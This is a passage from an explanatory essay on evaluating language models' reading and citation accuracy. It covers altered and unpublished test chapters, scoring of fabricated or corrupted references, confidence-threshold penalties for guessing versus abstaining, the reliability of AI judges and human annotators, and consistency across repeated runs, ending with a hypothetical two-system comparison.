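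The problems used for the application score can follow the working definition of understanding, for example by having the model classify new cases or notice errors. The type of problem affects the score. Dou and colleagues found that models were much better at applying explicit legal rules from a supplied text than at advising on complicated cases. For Qwen 3 Max, the difference was more than 25 percentage points.

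Strict marking can make a model look worse at reading than it is. Dou and colleagues mark each task against an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements and count it as solved only if the model meets them all. The best of the ten models they tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. But a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements would meet them all only about 26% of the time.

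Some requirements also concern the format of the answer. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of failures involved a format error, often alongside other mistakes. Someone testing comprehension should score the format requirements separately.

### Keeping memory out of the reading test

A model may do well on a chapter because it saw that chapter, or many like it, in training. Old test questions are especially unreliable for this reason. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B later scored over 26% on them without any documents.

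An unpublished chapter is a simple safeguard. A tester could ask an author for one due out next year, or pay a teacher to write one. Neither the chapter nor its questions should go online, and the tester should use a service that doesn't train on what users upload.

A model that has never seen a particular chapter on memory was still trained on a lot of text about the testing effect, so it may answer many of the questions without using the chapter. The condition without the chapter shows how many. If a model solves 70% of the new problems without the chapter and 75% with it, the chapter has helped very little, and the 75% mostly measures what the model had already learned in training.

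Dou and colleagues wanted tasks that models could solve only by reading the texts provided. Their experts invented some texts, including one on the legal system of a fictional country. They altered others, for example by changing scientific definitions, and took the rest from very recent or specialised material. When tested without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

Gu and colleagues tried another approach, which was to change only the names. They generated two matching collections of documents from facts in Wikidata, a public database. In one, Geoffrey Hinton keeps his name and in the other he becomes Caleb Ardent, while the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Questions about the two collections need the same reasoning, but memories of real people and places help with only one. The difference measures how much the model gains from memory:

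knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Suppose a model without documents scores 40% on questions with real names and 0% with invented ones. With retrieval, it scores 75% and 60%, so its advantage from memory shrinks from 40 points to 15 but doesn't disappear. Gu and colleagues found this general pattern in their tests. A low score on invented material alone would be harder to interpret, because the questions might be too difficult even with real names.

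Changing names works less well for most textbook chapters. Gu and colleagues deliberately left general knowledge intact, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. Giving Roediger and Karpicke new names wouldn't stop a model from recognising their experiment and recalling its result. The tester has to change the chapter's claims to test whether a model is reading the chapter.

### Chapters with altered claims

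In an altered version of the passage, students who reread might do worse on the immediate test but better after several days. The tester would then ask, "According to this chapter, how should someone prepare for an exam next week?" A model that follows the text will recommend rereading, while one that relies on memory will recommend recall practice.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of this kind that uses data tables. The researchers changed one or two values in each table and sorted the models' answers into three groups: those matching the altered table, those matching the original value, and other wrong answers. The same groups suit an altered chapter. They distinguish a model that ignored the text from one that tried to follow it and got confused, while an ordinary score would treat both as the same mistake.

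The researchers used both large and small changes, which is worth copying because a small change is easier to overlook and the model may treat a large one as a misprint. They report only 20 comparisons for each size of change, so their method is more useful than their scores.

The rest of an altered chapter has to be consistent with the change. If the tester reverses the result but leaves in a sentence advising students to practise recall, the chapter contradicts itself and neither answer is clearly wrong. The question should also include the words "according to this chapter", since without them a model could reasonably give the true answer. As with a misprint, a model should get full marks if it reports the altered claim and adds that it conflicts with other research.

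The tester should also ask the same questions about the unaltered chapter. Suppose a model gets 90% right on the original but only 60% on the altered version. If most of its wrong answers about the altered chapter match the original, it was probably relying partly on memory. If most of them match neither version, the new claims may have made the chapter harder to follow.

Removing information is another useful change. *Thomson* (2026) describes FaithEval, which includes 2,400 questions paired with relevant text that lacks a detail needed to answer them. For example, one text gives the number of people who drove to work alone in 2009 but has carpooling figures only from 2015. If asked which group was larger in 2009, the model should answer "unknown". Another 1,500 questions come with documents that contradict each other, and the model should point out the conflict instead of choosing a side.

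### Scoring a citation

A tester should first check whether the cited work exists. If it does, the tester should compare the citation's details with the published record, then read enough of the work to see whether it supports the claim.

existence = real works ÷ all references given

accuracy of details = real works with every checked detail right ÷ real works

support = real works that support the claim ÷ real works

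The last two scores exclude fabricated citations, which have no correct details to compare and no text to read. Both scores include corrupted citations, because a reader who can identify the work can still check whether it supports the claim.

Suppose a model gives 100 references and 80 of the works exist. Of those 80, 60 are cited with every detail correct and 72 support the claims they are cited for. The model scores 80% for existence, 75% for details and 90% for support. Its main problems are incorrect details and invented works, since the real works it cites usually support the claims.

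Some tools separate the first two steps. *CiteCheck* (2026) labels a reference "exact" if it matches a real publication, "minor" if the work is real but a detail is wrong, and "major" if it finds no sufficiently similar work. The last two labels roughly correspond to corrupted and fabricated citations. The tool doesn't check whether the work supports the claim.

It also helps to record which details of a citation are wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) treats a wrong title and a wrong DOI as different kinds of error because they need different corrections. A reader who has the right title can usually find the paper even if the DOI is wrong.

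Other researchers combine all the checks into one verdict. *CiteAudit* (2026) scores the title, authors, web address or identifier, publication venue and year, giving each a 1 if it is consistent with the record and a 0 if not. It then multiplies the five scores, so a single 0 makes the reference count as fake. This might be useful to an editor who wants a list of references to check, but it leaves out too much detail to be a good measure of a model, as three hypothetical systems show. Each gives 100 references and gets 70 completely right.

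| What is wrong with the other 30 | Existence | Details | Support | CiteAudit's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works don't exist | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| The year is wrong | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| The works don't support the claim | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

CiteAudit's rule gives the same score to the system that invented 30 papers and the one that gave the wrong year for 30, although a reader could probably find every paper the second system cited. It gives full marks to the third system, whose errors are the hardest to catch. If the rule also multiplied in a check for support, all three systems would score 70%, so it would be stricter but no more informative.

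A source often supports only part of a claim. For example, a paper might show that recall practice helps after a week, while the claim is that it helps after any delay. The tester could grade support as full, partial or none, and record the passage behind each grade so that someone else can check it. When the chapter is supplied, much of this work is unnecessary because the chapter already shows which source goes with which claim.

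### Scoring abstention

The citation formulas so far count only the references a model gives, so a model that answered one request in 100 and got it right would score 100% on all three. Counting right answers as a share of all requests fixes this but rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and give a way to set the size of the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

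expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than t, so a model that wants nothing but points should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' paper prints the penalty as 2 at this threshold, which appears to be a slip, since their formula gives 3.)

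Suppose two models each receive ten requests for a reference. The first answers all ten, getting six right and four wrong. The second gives five right answers and abstains five times.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Six right, four wrong | Five right, five abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −30 | 5 |

The model that always answers does better only if the threshold t is below 0.2. A student who plans to look up every reference may accept a low threshold, because a false lead wastes only a few minutes. A lawyer preparing a court filing would want a much higher one.

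The instructions should give the threshold and the penalty. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the model was more or less cautious than the tester intended. Kalai and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's answers at several thresholds. A model that can estimate how reliable its memory is should abstain more often as the threshold rises. If it gives the same ten references at every threshold, it either has very high confidence in them or is not following the instruction, and the tester can tell which by counting the wrong answers.

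The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as wrong. Deducting three points for a missing issue number would be excessive for most purposes, so the tester could apply the penalty only to fabricated citations and report errors in details separately. A stricter tester could require a reference to pass all three checks.

Abstention should be scored differently when the model has the chapter. "Unknown" is correct and should earn a point when the text lacks the answer, as in FaithEval, but when the text contains the answer, it is a failure to find or understand it. Dou and colleagues saw a few such failures, in which models declined to answer on the grounds that information was missing, though the text contained it. Testers should report results for the two kinds of question separately, because a model could do well on the first kind by always abstaining.

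### Errors in the marking

The formulas are only as good as the decisions that go into them, and databases, AI judges and people all make mistakes.

Database gaps mostly affect the existence score. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four other tools on the same 104 references, and the results varied widely. HalRef wrongly flagged 53 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 20, the fewest of the five, but missed 15 of the 33 problematic ones. HalluCiteChecker searches three databases that mainly cover computing, mathematics and physics, so it would be a poor choice for a psychology chapter.

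A reference that no database contains should be counted as unresolved until a person has looked for it. If 80 of 100 cited works exist, 12 clearly don't, and 8 are unresolved, the tester can report that 80% to 88% exist.

Researchers often use language models to judge explanations because checking thousands of statements by hand is slow. In Song and colleagues' test on news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sentences with errors and on those without) of 86.4% at deciding whether a sentence contained a factual error.

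That may sound good enough, but it can badly distort the score of a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's statements are unsupported, and the judge is right 86.4% of the time on both kinds of statement. It will flag

0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.136 ≈ 0.17

or about 17% of the statements. The model's measured faithfulness will be 83% instead of 95%, and about three-quarters of the flagged statements will be fine. A newer judge would probably do better, but the models it has to judge have improved too. As real errors become rarer, a larger share of the flagged ones will be false alarms.

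A tester can have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including statements it accepted, and use the results to correct the score. Using judges from more than one company also makes sense. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge all ten models, including itself. They found that it agreed with Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max more than 90% of the time, and that people judged its decisions accurate in over 90% of a sample of 100 answers.

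Human annotators may disagree even more than AI judges do. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel summaries. Two people marked each summary, so the researchers could compare two groups of annotators. For summaries of longer hotel descriptions, only about 18% of the second group's marks matched the first group's, and the second group found about 22% of the errors the first group had marked. F1, a kind of average of these two figures, was 0.199, where 1 means perfect agreement. For summaries of shorter descriptions, F1 was 0.106.

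Part of the disagreement was about how to label the errors. When the researchers ignored the type of error and required only that the marks overlap, F1 rose to 0.340 for longer descriptions and 0.284 for shorter ones. Many annotators also did the work badly, and only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

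AI judges didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o marked far more errors than the people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. A tester could have concluded that the summaries were terrible or nearly perfect, depending on which judge they used.

People may still be able to tell whether an explanation is faithful despite an F1 near 0.2, because the annotators had to find each error, mark its position and choose its type. Two people should agree more easily if the tester first splits the explanation into statements and asks for a yes or no on whether each one is faithful. They should work separately, and a third person can settle their disagreements. The tester should still report how often the first two agreed, because a difference of two percentage points between models means little if the annotators disagree about a fifth of the statements.

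Annotators who know the subject well can also catch errors that others miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess answers to questions about their own papers. When one answer described how a set of microphones was tested, a model developer noted only that crucial information was missing, while the scientist saw that the answer had skipped the main early test and got the order of events wrong.

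The researchers turned such comments into a list of 20 kinds of error and tried it with ten more scientists. Without it, the scientists noticed wrong and incomplete answers, but the list seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors. The study was small and relied on observation and interviews, so we can't tell from it how much a checklist helps. Still, giving annotators one takes little effort, and the person who wrote an unpublished chapter would be ideal to use it.

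### Asking more than once

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variations. They tested 18 models and ran each question several times.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every run and every variation in a family, their scores fell to an average of 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model with the highest score. All five succeeded on every family when they needed only one success in four attempts, so they could answer the questions but didn't do so consistently.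 Some of the other models were much less consistent, and one of the 18 had an 80-point gap between the two measures.

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It also doesn't test textbook explanations. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so for a chapter full of diagrams, a tester should score questions about the diagrams separately from questions about the text.

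The same method works well for chapters and references. The tester can write each question in four ways, run each version four times in new conversations, and report both the average share of right answers and the share of questions the model got right every time. For references, the tester can also count the questions for which the model fabricated a reference at least once. A model that sometimes abstains and sometimes gives the correct paper is inconsistent, but it is much less likely to mislead anyone than one that alternates between the correct paper and an invented one.

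If a model gets 60 of 100 references right and the references are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The margin would be wider if all 100 came from two or three topics, because errors often cluster by topic. Running the same 100 requests four times gives a better estimate for those requests, but it doesn't replace testing more chapters because it adds no new topics.

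### Two systems compared

The table shows hypothetical results for two systems. Both had the same unpublished chapters, and the tester asked for references 100 times in each of the last two conditions. A reference counts as right only if the work exists, every checked detail is correct, and the work supports the claim.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation, chapter supplied** | | |
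| Faithfulness | 97% | 92% |
| Coverage | 86% | 74% |
| New problems solved | 90% | 76% |
| Altered claims followed | 95% | 88% |
| **Explanation, chapter not supplied** | | |
| New problems solved | 62% | 55% |
| **Citation, chapter supplied** | | |
| Correct source named | 97% | 96% |
| **Citation, chapter not supplied** | | |
| Existence | 80% | 98% |
| Accuracy of details | 87% | 96% |
| Support | 89% | 96% |
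| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 35 / 5 | 50 / 5 / 45 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −45 | 35 |
| **Citation with retrieval** | | |
| Right / wrong / abstained | 92 / 3 / 5 | 88 / 2 / 10 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 83 | 82 |

System A is better at explaining the chapters. Having the chapter also raises the share of new problems System A solves by 28 percentage points, compared with 21 for System B. But System B is much safer to ask for references from memory.

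A leaderboard that counted only right answers would put System A first for citations too, with 60 right to System B's 50. With 100 requests each, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in wrong answers, 35 to 5, is far too large to be explained that way. System B scores higher at any threshold above 0.25.

The other citation conditions help explain System A's errors. When the chapter is in its input, it almost always names the correct source, so it can match a claim to its reference and copy the entry. Without the chapter, it guesses when it should abstain. With retrieval, most of the problem disappears and the two systems score almost the same. A student who can turn on a reliable search tool would probably do better with System A, but System B is the better choice for references without a search.
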